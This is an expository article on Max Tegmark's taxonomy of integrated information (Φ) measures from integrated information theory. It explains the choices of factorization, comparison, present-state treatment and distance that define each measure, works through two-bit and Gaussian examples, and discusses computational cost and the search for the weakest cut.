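# Tegmark's Taxonomy of Integrated Information Measures

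## Integrated information and the need to choose a measure

Integrated information (Φ) is meant to measure how far a system works as one whole rather than as separate parts. It is the central quantity of integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that the psychiatrist Giulio Tononi presented in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004). According to IIT, a system is conscious to the degree that it is causally integrated, and Φ is the amount of consciousness in it. Researchers have since proposed many formulas for Φ, which can give different values for the same system. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, classified these formulas by four choices that define each measure, and rejected most of the possible combinations.

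### Why the theory needs a number

Tononi compared a photodiode with a person, both facing a blank screen. When the screen lights up, the photodiode beeps and the person sees light. Both distinguish light from dark, but the photodiode has only two states, so entering one of them yields 1 bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin. The person could have entered a different state for every frame of every film ever made, so seeing plain light rules out all of those states and yields far more information.

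On Tononi's view, consciousness requires integration as well as information. The sensor of a one-megapixel camera is in effect a million photodiodes, and if each has two states, the sensor can register a million bits. Yet nobody thinks the camera is conscious. Its photodiodes have no effect on one another, so the camera would perform exactly as before if someone cut the chip into a million pieces. In contrast, surgery that splits the brain's two hemispheres leaves, in Tononi's interpretation, two subjects of experience, each with a smaller repertoire of states. The symbol Φ combines an I for information with an O for the single entity that contains it.

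A numerical measure is needed for hard cases, where verbal report and behaviour are poor guides to consciousness. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) mentions newborn babies, bats, fruit flies, patients in a vegetative state and machines that answer difficult questions better than people do. A formula that got the familiar cases right (why experience fades in early sleep although the brain stays active, or why the cerebellum contributes so little although it has more neurons than the areas that matter) might extend to these unfamiliar ones.

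Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) claim in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* that the physical properties on IIT's list are necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and that Φ is the quantity of consciousness. As Tegmark remarks, it is fairly uncontroversial that integration is necessary, but whether it is sufficient is controversial. Testing either claim on a brain or a computer requires first deciding how to calculate Φ.

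### How the candidates multiplied

Tononi's own group has changed the calculation several times. IIT 1.0, from 2004, replaces the outputs of one part of the system with random noise, measures how much the other part's responses vary with that noise, then repeats this in the opposite direction and adds the two results. The sum describes a capacity of the system, not its present state. IIT 2.0, which Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) set out in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, assigns a value to each state. This value measures how far the state narrows down the earlier states that could have caused it, beyond what the parts narrow down separately. IIT 3.0, from 2014, covers effects as well as causes, examines every subset of the system's elements, and compares probability distributions by the earth mover's distance, which is the minimum average distance that probability must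 move to turn one distribution into another.

IIT's measure had been revised twice by the time Tegmark wrote, and there have been more revisions since. IIT 4.0 introduced another way of comparing distributions, the "intrinsic difference". *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, April 2026) amended the measure again so that a single unit that always copies its own state scores zero, on the grounds that such a unit has no alternative states.

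Two practical problems led researchers outside Tononi's group to write their own formulas. The first is that the IIT 3.0 measure takes too long to compute for all but tiny systems. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018) put the practical limit at about 10 to 12 elements in *PyPhi*, which describes the software Tononi's group maintains for computing the measure. Barrett and Seth (2011) identified the second problem, which affects the IIT 2.0 measure, in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*. That measure starts from a distribution in which every past state is equally likely. Such a distribution is easy to write down for a set of on–off switches, but none exists for a voltage, which can take any value on an unbounded scale, and brain recordings mostly consist of quantities like voltages.

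Barrett and Seth therefore used the system's actual distribution over time. They subtracted the information that each part's present state carries about its own past from the information that the whole's present state carries about its past. This measure is much easier to apply to laboratory data, but it can be negative, and a negative amount of integration is hard to interpret.

Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, introduced four more measures, all based on synergy, which is roughly the information that several sources provide only in combination. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, tested six measures on simulated eight-node networks and found that no two agreed consistently across all the analyses. So a finding that one network is more integrated than another may depend on the measure as much as on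 the networks.

Tegmark's paper appeared in PLoS Computational Biology in November 2016. It aimed to classify existing and new measures by their desirable properties, and to derive versions fast enough to compute on real laboratory data. Tegmark noted that the analysis concerns only integration, and that a true measure of consciousness may have further requirements. IIT itself has some, such as the rule that among overlapping systems only the most integrated one is conscious. A large Φ in Tegmark's sense is therefore not enough to show that a system is conscious, even for someone who accepts IIT.

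### Cutting the system in two

All the measures Tegmark considers are calculated in two steps. The first is to divide the system into parts A and B with an imaginary cut and calculate φ (small phi), which measures how much the two parts affect each other. The second is to repeat this for every cut under consideration and take the smallest φ as Φ. Tegmark calls the cut with the smallest φ the "cruelest cut", and Tononi called it the informational "weakest link".

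An example from Balduzzi and Tononi shows why φ is defined by the cut with the smallest value. In a system of four elements, 1 and 3 copy each other at every step, and so do 2 and 4. A cut that separates 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 splits both pairs, and the information across it is 4 bits. A cut that separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 splits neither pair, so the information across it is 0, and so is φ. This is the right result because the four elements are really two separate systems. An average over cuts would be above 0, which would wrongly suggest that the four elements are integrated as a whole.

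The recipe handles unequal parts poorly. A part with a single bit can share very little information with the rest of the system, however the two are connected, so an unrestricted search tends to favour cuts that separate a very small part from the rest. To correct for this, Balduzzi and Tononi divided each value by the capacity of the smaller part when choosing the cut, then reported the undivided value. Tegmark left the problem open. The number of cuts also grows steeply with the size of the system, so Φ takes far more computation than φ.

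Here, as in Tegmark's paper, φ is the value for one cut and Φ is the smallest such value. Later versions of IIT use the symbols differently. In Oizumi and colleagues' version, φ describes a single mechanism inside the system and Φ describes the whole structure that the mechanisms form. In Albantakis and colleagues' version, Φ is a sum of many small φ values.

### The tools, on a system of two bits

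The smallest system that one can cut has two bits, A and B. There is only one way to cut it, so Φ and φ are equal. Suppose that the bits swap values at every time step, and that the present state is equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11, with A written first.

The *joint distribution*, p, lists the probability of every pairing of a present state with a next state. Two bits have four possible present states and four possible next states, so the list has 16 entries. For the swap, four entries are 1/4, including the one for 01 followed by 10, and the other twelve are 0. The list grows quickly with the number of bits, reaching 1,024 entries for five bits.

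Dividing each entry by the probability of its present state gives the *transition matrix*, M. Its entries are M_ji = p_ij / p_i, where i is the present state, j is the next state and p_i is the probability of i. For the swap, M is as follows.

| Next state | From 00 | From 01 | From 10 | From 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

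Every column adds up to 1 because the system must be in some state at the next step. Using such a matrix means assuming that the next state depends only on the present state. This assumption is less restrictive than it appears because, as Tegmark points out, if a finite stretch of the past also matters, one can count it as part of the present state. Someone who built the system may know M exactly, but someone who only watches it run may never see some of its states and so cannot fill in their columns.

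*Factorization* replaces M with two smaller matrices, one for each part, as if the parts did not interact. Write i and i′ for the present values of A and B, and j and j′ for their next values. The replacement matrix has entries M^A_ji × M^B_j′i′, which is the probability that A goes from i to j times the probability that B goes from i′ to j′. This would reproduce M exactly if each bit kept its own value, but it fails when the bits swap values. A's next value comes from B, so given only A's present value, its next value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every entry of M^A is therefore 1/2, and the same is true of M^B. In the factorized system, each state leads to each of the four states, including itself, with probability 1/4.

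This failure can be measured using three quantities from information theory. *Entropy* measures uncertainty and is given by S = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. The present state of the two bits has four equally likely possibilities, so its entropy is 2 bits.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits you learn about one variable by knowing another: I(X; Y) = S(X) + S(Y) − S(X, Y), where the last term is the entropy of the pair. The mutual information between the present A and the next B is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, because the present A determines the next B. Between the present A and the next A it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits, so A looks random when observed alone.

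*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), Σ p log₂(p/q), is the information lost when a distribution q stands in for the true distribution p. One can think of it as the average number of extra bits needed per observation to compress data from p with a code designed for q. Describing a fair coin as one that lands heads three times in four loses about 0.21 bits per toss. Describing that biased coin as fair loses about 0.19, so the order of p and q matters. Mutual information is the KL divergence with the joint distribution of two variables as p and the product of their separate distributions as q. It measures the information lost by treating the two variables as independent.

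For the swap, the true joint distribution has four entries of 1/4, and the factorized system, started from the same present states, has sixteen entries of 1/16. Each of the four transitions that occur contributes 1/4 × log₂(1/4 ÷ 1/16), or half a bit, so φ is 2 bits. This measure, which Tegmark labels φ^M, is the KL divergence between the real two-time distribution and its best separable approximation. No other pair of matrices for A and B would bring the divergence below 2 bits.

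Small changes to the rule change φ^M as one would hope. If both bits keep their own values, φ^M is 0. If A keeps its value and B copies A, so that influence runs only from A to B, it is 1 bit. If the bits still swap but each copy is wrong one time in ten, it falls from 2 bits to about 1.06, because the next state is now partly random even when the current state of the whole system is known.

The other measures in the taxonomy work the same way. Each replaces the real system with one whose parts do not interact, using either the best available factorization or one built by a fixed rule, and φ is the size of the resulting error. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) describes the versions of IIT in much the same way, as differing mainly in which cut-up system they use for comparison and how they measure the difference. These choices change the result even for a two-bit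 system. For the swap, φ^M is 2 bits, but φ^2.5, another of Tegmark's preferred measures, is 1 bit because it scores the error for one part at a time.

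## The four choices that define a measure

φ^M and φ^2.5 give the swap different values because they rest on different choices. Tegmark describes almost every measure by four such choices: how to factorize the transition matrix, which probability distributions to compare, what to treat as known about the present state, and how to measure the distance between the distributions. Each option has a letter, and four letters in a row name a measure.

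| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Factorization | n: noising; m: mild noising; o: optimal for an unknown state; x: optimal for a known state; a: optimal on average over known states |
| Comparison | t: present and next states together; f: next state of the whole; a: next state of part A; p: past state of part A |
| Present state | u: unknown; s: unknown, with the parts assumed independent; k: known |
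| Distance | k: KL divergence; 1: L1 norm; 2: L2 norm; h: Hilbert-space distance; s: Shannon–Jensen distance; e: earth mover's distance; m: mismatched decoding |

The measure φ^otuk, also written φ^M, uses the optimal factorization (o), compares the distributions over both times (t), treats the present state as unknown (u) and applies KL divergence (k). The letters a and k change meaning with position, and Tegmark usually drops the final k for KL divergence. The k in φ^oak is therefore the third letter and means that the present state is known.

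### How to factorize the matrix

Noising, the method IIT uses, predicts A's next value by keeping A's present value and replacing B with noise in which every state of B is equally likely. The result depends only on the system's mechanism and not on how often the system visits each state, which will appeal to anyone who thinks that integration belongs to the mechanism alone. But noising does not work for voltages, the same problem that Barrett and Seth found in IIT 2.0. Mild noising avoids this problem by drawing the noise from B's actual distribution, so if B is 1 nine times in ten, the noise is also 1 nine times in ten.

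Either method can overestimate integration, because some other pair of matrices may come closer to the real system. The optimal factorization is the closest pair. With KL divergence, the best matrix for A is the one an observer would estimate by watching A alone, M^A_ji = P(A is i, then j) / P(A is i).

For example, suppose that two bits, A and B, swap values, that each is 0 half the time, and that they agree nine times in ten. A's next value is B's present value, which usually equals A's own. The optimal factorization therefore gives A a 9/10 chance of keeping its value, while noising and mild noising both give it 1/2. The average error in predicting A is about 0.47 bits with the optimal factorization and 1 bit with the other two. The optimal factorization is better only on average. When the bits disagree, its error is about 3.3 bits, while the error of the other two is still 1 bit.

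The three versions of "optimal" differ in what they optimize. Option o uses the single pair of matrices that best reproduces the two-time distribution. Option a uses the single pair that minimizes the error for a known present state, averaged over all present states. Options o and a are the same, because the sum of each state's error weighted by its probability is exactly the KL divergence between the two-time distributions. Option x uses a new pair for every present state and behaves very differently, as the two-bit examples below show.

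In Tegmark's numerical experiments, options n, m and o usually gave similar values, so the choice among them matters less than the other choices do.

### What to compare, and what to treat as known

The fullest comparison covers present and next states together. Other options compare only the predictions for the next state, either of the whole system or of part A. Comparing less makes it easier for φ to be low. In Tegmark's example, A is the photoreceptors in your retina and B is the rest of your brain. Ignoring the signals from the retina makes the brain's future harder to predict, so option f gives φ above 0. Option a compares only predictions of the retina's future, which the rest of the brain does not help to predict, so it gives 0.

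According to IIT, the right answer is 0, because a system can be conscious only if it has effects on itself. Anything that only sends signals to the system, or only receives signals from it, is therefore part of the unconscious outside world. Option p is meant for the receiving case. The joint distribution of two states doesn't favour either direction of time, so one can also calculate a reversed matrix, which gives the probability of each earlier state given the later one. Option p uses this matrix to measure how much better A's earlier state can be identified from the whole system's later state than from A's later state alone.

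Option u describes the present state by how often each possible state occurs, and gives one value of φ for the whole system. Proponents of IIT prefer option k, which gives a value for each state, on the grounds that a conscious system by definition knows its own state. Option s keeps the separate distributions of the two parts but discards any correlation between them, which helps if a measure would otherwise count an initial correlation as integration. Tegmark left out the option of treating all states as equally likely because it is unrealistic for brains. Under that assumption, typical neurons would be firing about half the time, which is more extreme than an epileptic seizure.

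### How to measure the distance

Tegmark judged the seven distances by five criteria. A distance should be positive unless the distributions are identical, grow as they become more different, have an intuitive interpretation, be easy to compute, and be symmetric, so that exchanging the distributions makes no difference. KL divergence fails only the symmetry criterion. It is also the only distance for which Tegmark could derive the optimal factorization exactly. The L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared differences, came close but gave unwieldy formulas.

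The earth mover's distance is symmetric, and IIT 3.0 adopted it on conceptual grounds. Unlike KL divergence, it depends on how far apart the states are. Suppose a three-bit system is certain to go to 000. One factorized version gives 000 and 001 a probability of 1/2 each, and another gives 000 and 111 a probability of 1/2 each. The KL divergence is 1 bit in both cases, but the earth mover's distance, counting bit flips, is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Anyone who thinks that probability placed on a nearby state should count as a smaller error has a reason to prefer the earth mover's distance, but it is too slow to compute for all but small systems.

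The asymmetry of KL divergence may not matter much. For example, φ^M with KL divergence reduces to a difference between two mutual informations, so it treats A and B alike.

### From 420 combinations to 21 formulas

Five factorizations, four comparisons, three ways to treat the present state and seven distances make 5 × 4 × 3 × 7 = 420 combinations. The choice of distance doesn't affect whether a combination is zero or undefined, so one can fix it as KL divergence, which leaves 60. Most of these are zero, undefined or duplicates. For instance, when the present state is unknown, the optimal factorization perfectly predicts the distribution of A's next state, so φ^oau is always 0. Only 16 distinct formulas remain: four each for noising and mild noising, seven for the optimal factorization and one for option x.

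Tegmark's list adds five more formulas, for a total of 21. One is φ^MD, which uses mismatched decoding as the distance. Another is Barrett and Seth's φ^B, and the remaining three each take the smaller of two coded measures.

To write these down, let x^A stand for A's present and next values together, x0^A for its present value and x1^A for its next value, and likewise for B. Then:

φ^M = I(x^A; x^B) − I(x0^A; x0^B)

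This is the information that the two parts' histories share, minus what the parts already shared at the start. In the same notation, Barrett and Seth's measure is:

φ^B = I(x0; x1) − I(x0^A; x1^A) − I(x0^B; x1^B)

Writing both formulas in terms of entropies gives φ^B = φ^M − I(x1^A; x1^B). The last term is the information that the parts share at the end, and φ^B is negative whenever this term exceeds φ^M.

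The third candidate measure is φ^2.5'' = min{φ^oak, φ^opk}. Its effect term, φ^oak, is the KL divergence between two predictions of A's next state, one from the whole system and one from A alone. The cause term, φ^opk, is the same divergence for A's past state.

### Four two-bit systems

Each system below has two bits, A and B. In the frozen system, both bits are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability, and they never change. In one-way copying, the bits start random and independent, then A keeps its value and B copies A. The swap starts the same way. In the shared-noise system, the state 00 leads to 00 or 11 with equal probability. The last column, φ^xfk, is the measure that option x produces. All values are in bits.

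| System | φ^M | φ^B | φ^2.5'' | φ^xfk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, perfectly correlated bits | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| One-way copying | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared noise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The frozen bits do not interact, so φ should be 0. The whole system carries 1 bit about its past, and each part carries that same bit, so φ^B subtracts it twice and equals −1. Tegmark rejects φ^B for this reason. Adding back the information that the parts share in their final state turns φ^B into φ^M, which is never negative because it is a KL divergence.

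The φ^xfk column shows a different fault. This measure is I(x1^A; x1^B | x0), the information that the parts' next values share once the present state of the whole is known. In a deterministic system the present state determines the next one, so φ^xfk is always 0. It is 0 for the swap, in which each bit depends entirely on the other, and 1 for the shared-noise system, in which neither bit affects the other. Tegmark calls it highly undesirable that deterministic systems always score 0 and drops option x, although Mayner and colleagues have since revised IIT's own measure so that fully deterministic systems score 0.

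One-way copying separates φ^M, which is 1, from φ^2.5'', which is 0. Someone who wants to know whether the parts are connected at all should prefer φ^M, and someone who accepts IIT's argument about the outside world should prefer φ^2.5''. Tegmark lists φ^2.5'' as vanishing for every one-way system, but this is certain only if one calculates it for each part in turn and keeps the smaller result. For example, suppose that B keeps its value, while A's next value is 1 exactly when A and B now differ. Influence runs only from B to A, yet if the bits start random and independent, the cause and effect terms for part A are both 1 bit, and so is φ^2.5''. For part B, the effect term is 0, so φ^2.5'' is 0.

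### The shortlist

Several other formulas are ruled out for similar reasons. φ^ots and φ^ofs can be above 0 when the parts do not interact, and both equal 1 bit for the frozen system. Four of the noising measures (φ^nas, φ^nps, φ^mas and φ^mps) tend to be tiny, and Tegmark argues that they measure only how far noising falls short of the optimal factorization. φ^ofu is also small, at most about 0.28 bits in the numerical experiments.

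Nine candidates remain, and six of them pair up to form the three measures of the φ^2.5 family. Each measure takes the smaller of an effect term and a cause term, as IIT 3.0 does, but uses KL divergence. φ^2.5 uses noising, and its cause term is the IIT 2.0 measure, hence the name. φ^2.5' uses mild noising, so it works for voltages, and φ^2.5'' uses the optimal factorization.

These three bring the number of attractive measures in Tegmark's results section to seven. The other four are φ^M; its state-dependent version φ^M_kk', whose average over all present states is φ^M; φ^MD; and φ^3.0, the IIT 3.0 measure, which does not fit the four-letter scheme because it compares every subset of the system. The conclusions list only six, omitting φ^MD without explanation.

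Tegmark raises the objection that φ^2.5 and φ^2.5' might measure only the shortcomings of noising, since both would vanish under an optimal factorization. They do vanish under option x, but under option o they become φ^2.5'', which is 1 bit for the swap.

### Does shared noise count as integration?

The shared-noise system is harder to judge than the other three. Its present state carries no information about its next state, and neither bit affects the other, yet φ^M is 1 bit because the same random event sets both.

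Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016) argue in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* that integrated information is the information that the whole generates beyond what its parts generate. It should therefore never be negative, and never exceed I(x0; x1), the information that the whole system carries from one time to the next. φ^B can be negative, and stochastic interaction can exceed I(x0; x1), so both are ruled out. Stochastic interaction is φ^M with time reversed, and equals φ^M whenever the system's statistics are constant over time.

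They demonstrated both failures on a simulated pair of units with correlated noise. Stochastic interaction rose steadily with the noise correlation even when the units were unconnected. With connections of moderate strength, φ^B turned negative once the correlation passed about 0.2. The same failures appeared in recordings from the surface of an awake monkey's brain, where φ^B was negative at short time lags and stochastic interaction stayed large at long lags, even though the present then carried almost no information about the past.

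Their alternative, which Tegmark labels φ^MD, treats integration as a loss in decoding, where decoding means guessing the system's past state from its present state. With the true transition probabilities, you can extract I(x0; x1) bits. With probabilities that treat the parts as independent, you extract a smaller amount, I*, and φ^MD = I(x0; x1) − I*. This always lies between the two limits. For the four systems in the table, φ^MD is 0, 0, 2 and 0, in order.

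Tegmark considers it debatable whether a measure should count shared noise. The argument against is that no information flows between the parts, while the argument for is that information flowing into both from a common source does link them. φ^M and φ^MD gave similar values for 3,000 randomly generated systems, so the choice matters mainly where correlated noise outweighs causal influence. In an extreme case, two bits always match but take a new random value at each step. φ^M is then 1 bit, which Tegmark concedes is "arguably undesirable".

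Later work suggests that the answer depends on where the noise comes from. Langer and Ay (2020) write in *Complexity as Causal Information Integration* that stochastic interaction is a reasonable measure for a system free of outside influences, but that it counts an outside influence as an internal connection. They also report that Kanwal and colleagues found systems with no outside influence in which the connections between parts alone contribute more than I(x0; x1), which is a case against the upper limit. Langer and Ay's own measure adds a hidden variable to the factorized system to represent a possible common cause. This seems the better way to put the question, because the probabilities of the shared-noise system are the same whether an outside coin toss sets both bits or the bits settle on a common value between observations, and no formula that uses only those probabilities can distinguish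 the two cases.

### Deriving the distance from axioms

A shortlist of six or seven still leaves the choice partly to taste. Tegmark hoped that someone would derive one or several measures from a few attractive axioms, as Claude Shannon derived the formula for entropy. Tononi's group has since offered such a derivation for one distance, the intrinsic difference that Albantakis and colleagues use in IIT 4.0. For distributions p and q, it is:

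ID(p, q) = max p log(p/q)

KL divergence sums p log(p/q) over all states, whereas the intrinsic difference is the largest value of p log(p/q) for any single state. Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2020), in *A measure for intrinsic information*, proved that only the intrinsic difference and its multiples have three properties. *Causality*, the only one of the three that KL divergence has, means that the value is zero only when p and q are identical. *Specificity* means that the value reflects a single state and not an average. *Intrinsicality* means that adding a noiseless channel adds its information to the total, while adding a channel of pure noise with m states divides the total by m.

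In their example, one noiseless wire carries 1 bit by either measure. If seven wires of pure noise are added and the receiver sees only the combined eight-bit symbol, the KL divergence is still 1 bit, since an engineer could recover the signal with a suitable code. The intrinsic difference falls to 1/128 bit, because a receiver with no access to the wiring must use each symbol as received, and the symbol is correct only one time in 128.

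In *Mechanism Integrated Information* (2021), Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues matched the three properties to IIT's postulates, the physical requirements that the theory derives from features of experience. They argue that the measure must be unique because the amount of consciousness in a system cannot depend on which formula a researcher picks.

The proof of uniqueness is only as persuasive as the properties it assumes. Barbosa and colleagues concede that dividing by the number of noise states may look "somewhat arbitrary". They reply that if information concerns one specific state, adding n equally likely possibilities divides that state's probability by n. They also changed the specificity property between the 2020 paper, which counts only states that become more probable, and the 2021 paper, which takes the absolute value so that a state that becomes less probable can also determine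 the result. Each formula is unique given its own version of the property, and neither proof covers the factorization, the comparison or the treatment of the present state.

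## Computing a measure and checking the result

The work of computing Φ has two parts, calculating φ for a single cut and finding the cut where φ is smallest.

### Counting the work

A system of b bits has 2^b states, so its transition matrix has 2^b rows and 2^b columns. For ten bits, the matrix has about a million entries. A 300-bit system has more states than there are particles in the universe, as Tegmark points out, and a human brain has about 10^11 neurons.

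The number of cuts grows more slowly. Each of the b bits goes into part A or part B, which makes 2^b arrangements. Exchanging A and B leaves the cut unchanged, and an arrangement with an empty part is not a cut, so there are 2^(b−1) − 1 cuts, or 511 for ten bits.

In his conclusions, Tegmark gives a far larger number of cuts, about 2^(2^b), and describes the total computation as doubly exponential. For ten bits, that number would have 309 digits. The slip seems to come from the letter n, which stands for the number of elements in the paper's formula for equal cuts but for the number of states in its conclusions. A cut divides the elements, not the states. If the work for one cut is proportional to the size of the matrix, the total grows roughly as 8^b, so each extra bit makes the calculation about eight times longer. The calculation is still infeasible for brains, but ten bits take only about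 half a billion steps, which a laptop can finish in seconds.

IIT's own versions require much more computation. In IIT 3.0, the program pairs every group of elements with every group whose past or future it might constrain, and finds the weakest cut of each pair. It then cuts the system as a whole and repeats the process for each candidate subsystem. According to Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, the time for n binary elements grows as n × 53^n, so each extra element multiplies it by more than 50. There are also more cuts to try, because an element's earlier and later states can fall on different sides. Krohn and Ostwald (2016), in *Computing Integrated Information*, count 2^(2d−1) − 1 such cuts for d variables. For ten variables, that is 524,287 cuts, compared with 511 if each variable's two states must stay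 on the same side.

IIT 4.0 also allows cuts into more than two parts and cuts that block influence in only one direction. Griffith estimates that finding the right cut takes on the order of n! steps. The full calculation nests searches over cuts, possible causes and effects, and subsets of the system. In *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, Mayeux (2026) proves results about large systems without evaluating them, and reports that exact evaluation stops at "roughly a dozen units". The limit was about the same in 2018.

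### The Gaussian shortcut

The transition matrix would be infinite for voltages and other continuous quantities. Tegmark avoids it by assuming that the present and next values together follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many variables. Means and covariances completely determine such a distribution. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. Barrett and Seth had already used this assumption for their measures, and Tegmark extended it to most of the taxonomy.

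Under this assumption the next state is always a weighted sum of the present values plus noise, and the noise has the same spread whatever the present state is. If x0 and x1 are the present and next states, measured from their means, then:

x1 = W x0 + noise

Each entry of W (which Tegmark writes as a bold A) is the weight of one variable's influence on another. One can calculate W and the covariance matrix of the noise, Σ, directly from the covariances in a recording. Finding the best separable approximation then means predicting each part from its own past alone. If Σ_A and Σ_B are the covariance matrices of the errors in those two predictions, φ^M is:

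φ^M = ½ ln( |Σ_A| |Σ_B| / |Σ| )

The bars denote determinants. For a single variable the determinant is the variance of the error, and for several it measures the joint spread of the errors. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the result is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

In a system of two variables, A and B, each variable's next value is 0.5 times the other's last value plus independent noise of variance 1. Once the system settles, each variable's variance v satisfies v = 0.25v + 1, so v = 4/3. A and B are uncorrelated at any one time, so A's last value doesn't help predict its next one. Predicting A from its own past therefore leaves an error variance of 4/3, and the same is true of B. Predicting both variables from their joint past leaves only the noise, whose covariance matrix has determinant 1. So φ^M = ½ ln(4/3 × 4/3) = ln(4/3), which is 0.288 nats or 0.415 bits.

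The slowest steps are matrix operations that take time proportional to b³ for b variables. Doubling the number of variables makes the calculation take about eight times as long, whereas in a system of bits, adding just one bit quadruples the size of the matrix.

The Gaussian formula relies on covariances, which capture only linear relations. Suppose that a unit's next value is 1 exactly when two independent fair bits differ. The two bits together determine that value, but its covariance with each of them is 0, so the formula detects no influence. Mediano and colleagues warn that the Gaussian assumption does not always fit real data well, and give the spiking of neural populations as an example. They also found that the published Gaussian formula for φ^MD was wrong, and derived a corrected one.

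### Searching for the weakest cut

The shortcut makes φ faster to compute but doesn't reduce the number of cuts. A recording with 100 channels has about 6 × 10^29 of them. Considering only cuts into equal halves helps little, since 8 variables have 35 such cuts and 16 have 6,435 (Tegmark's figure of 12,870 counts each one twice). That is about a 184-fold increase, whereas it would be only fourfold if the number grew as the square of the number of variables, as Mediano and colleagues state.

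Tegmark avoids searching through the possible cuts by treating W as a network, with a directed link from one variable to another wherever the weight is not zero. If the network falls into two separate pieces, and the noise in different variables is independent, φ is 0 for the cut between them. A computer can find separate pieces quickly, without trying any cuts. Most real networks are in one piece, so the method removes all links weaker than some threshold and adjusts the threshold until the largest connected piece contains about half the variables. It then cuts the system between that piece and the rest, and uses the φ of that cut to estimate Φ.

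The definition of "connected" depends on the measure. For φ^M, two variables are connected if any chain of links joins them, whichever way the arrows point. For the φ^2.5 family, which is meant to be zero for one-way systems, two variables belong to the same piece only if you can follow arrows from each to the other.

Tegmark tested the method for φ^M on 7,000 random systems of 16 variables, which are small enough to check every equal cut. The weights in each system came from two random blocks with no links between them, plus a random matrix linking all the variables. The strength of this matrix varied from 0.1 to 10, so some systems had an obvious place to cut and others had none.

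| Largest φ over all equal cuts, divided by the smallest | Result |
|---|---|
| Above 3 | Correct cut in 99.96% of systems |
| Above 2 | Correct cut in 95% of systems |
| Below about 2 | Median overestimate of up to 15% |

Any error from choosing the wrong cut is an overestimate, because no cut can have a φ below the minimum. These errors are largest when all the cuts have similar values, and the choice of cut then matters little.

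However, the test suited the method because the noise was independent in every system. The method ignores correlated noise, which φ^M counts as integration. For example, suppose variables 1 and 2 share most of their noise, as do 3 and 4, while weak links join 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. The method keeps the linked variables together and cuts through both pairs that share noise, which gives a large φ^M. Separating 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 gives a smaller one. Tegmark proposes running the method a second time on the covariances between variables instead of the weights, and keeping whichever cut gives the smaller φ. This would find the better cut here.

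Mediano and colleagues describe two other approaches. Toker and Sommer use standard methods for finding clusters in networks to propose a small number of cuts, then calculate φ for each and take the smallest value. Their method handles networks with hundreds of nodes, and trying several cuts gives some protection against a single bad guess, but nobody can check the answer by exhaustive search at that size. Hidaka and Oizumi use a property called submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which adding an element to a large set increases a quantity by no more than adding it to a smaller set inside the large one. An algorithm can minimize such a quantity exactly without trying every cut. But they minimize the mutual information between the parts at a single moment, and as of 2018 their method did not extend to normalized measures, which correct for the size of the parts.

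### Cuts that leave unequal parts

Tegmark's tests all split the system into equal halves, which avoids the bias towards very small parts. This bias is severe for φ^M because a one-bit part has a history of only two bits, its present value and its next one, so cutting it off never gives a φ^M above 2 bits. If Φ is the minimum over all cuts, even a system of a million densely interacting bits cannot have a Φ above 2 bits. Tegmark describes randomly generated systems whose Φ, computed with equal halves, grows in proportion to the number of bits.

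Balduzzi and Tononi's correction was to choose the cut with the lowest ratio of φ to the capacity of the smaller part, then report that cut's undivided φ. In Mayeux's account, IIT 4.0 works the same way but divides by the number of connections the cut severs. If several cuts tie, IIT 4.0 uses the largest of their undivided φ values.

Choosing a cut by its normalized φ but reporting its unnormalized φ can make the result jump. For example, a four-bit system might have one cut that removes a single bit, with a φ of 0.5 and a capacity of 1, and another that separates two pairs, with a φ of 0.98 and a capacity of 2. The second cut has the lower ratio of φ to capacity, 0.49 against 0.5, so Φ is 0.98. If the link between the pairs strengthens slightly, raising the second φ to 1.02 and its ratio to 0.51, the first cut has the lower ratio. Φ then falls by nearly half, to 0.5, even though the connection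 is stronger. Mediano and colleagues note that normalization causes such instabilities and also amplifies numerical errors.

Griffith's case against normalization assumes that Φ should measure how far a system resists every possible division. Cutting off one element is then a division like any other, and there is no reason to discount it. Without normalization, the weakest cut for synergy-based measures always divides the system into exactly two parts, which reduces the search from on the order of n! steps to 2^n. IIT 4.0 normalizes to find the "fault line" between two large groups joined by a narrow bridge, and to avoid separating one unit from the rest by default. Griffith argues that this is a search for a system's modules, and that faster methods for finding modules already exist.

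Both aims are reasonable, but they require different numbers. Tegmark's four letters don't indicate which aim a researcher has chosen, so two laboratories could report different values of Φ^M for the same recording. Tegmark set this choice aside as independent of the taxonomy, but in practice researchers have to make it in addition to the other four.

### Comparing measures on the same systems

Mediano and colleagues avoided this problem by using only equal cuts, without normalization. They studied Gaussian networks of two or eight nodes, varying the strength and layout of the connections and the correlation of the noise. One of their six measures was stochastic interaction, which equals φ^M in these systems.

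The two-node network confirmed that correlated noise inflates φ^M, which grew without limit as the correlation approached 1. φ^MD fell towards 0 over the same range. The researchers consider this the right behaviour because nodes driven by identical noise become copies of each other. They conclude that stochastic interaction mostly reflects correlated noise and responds little to connection strength.

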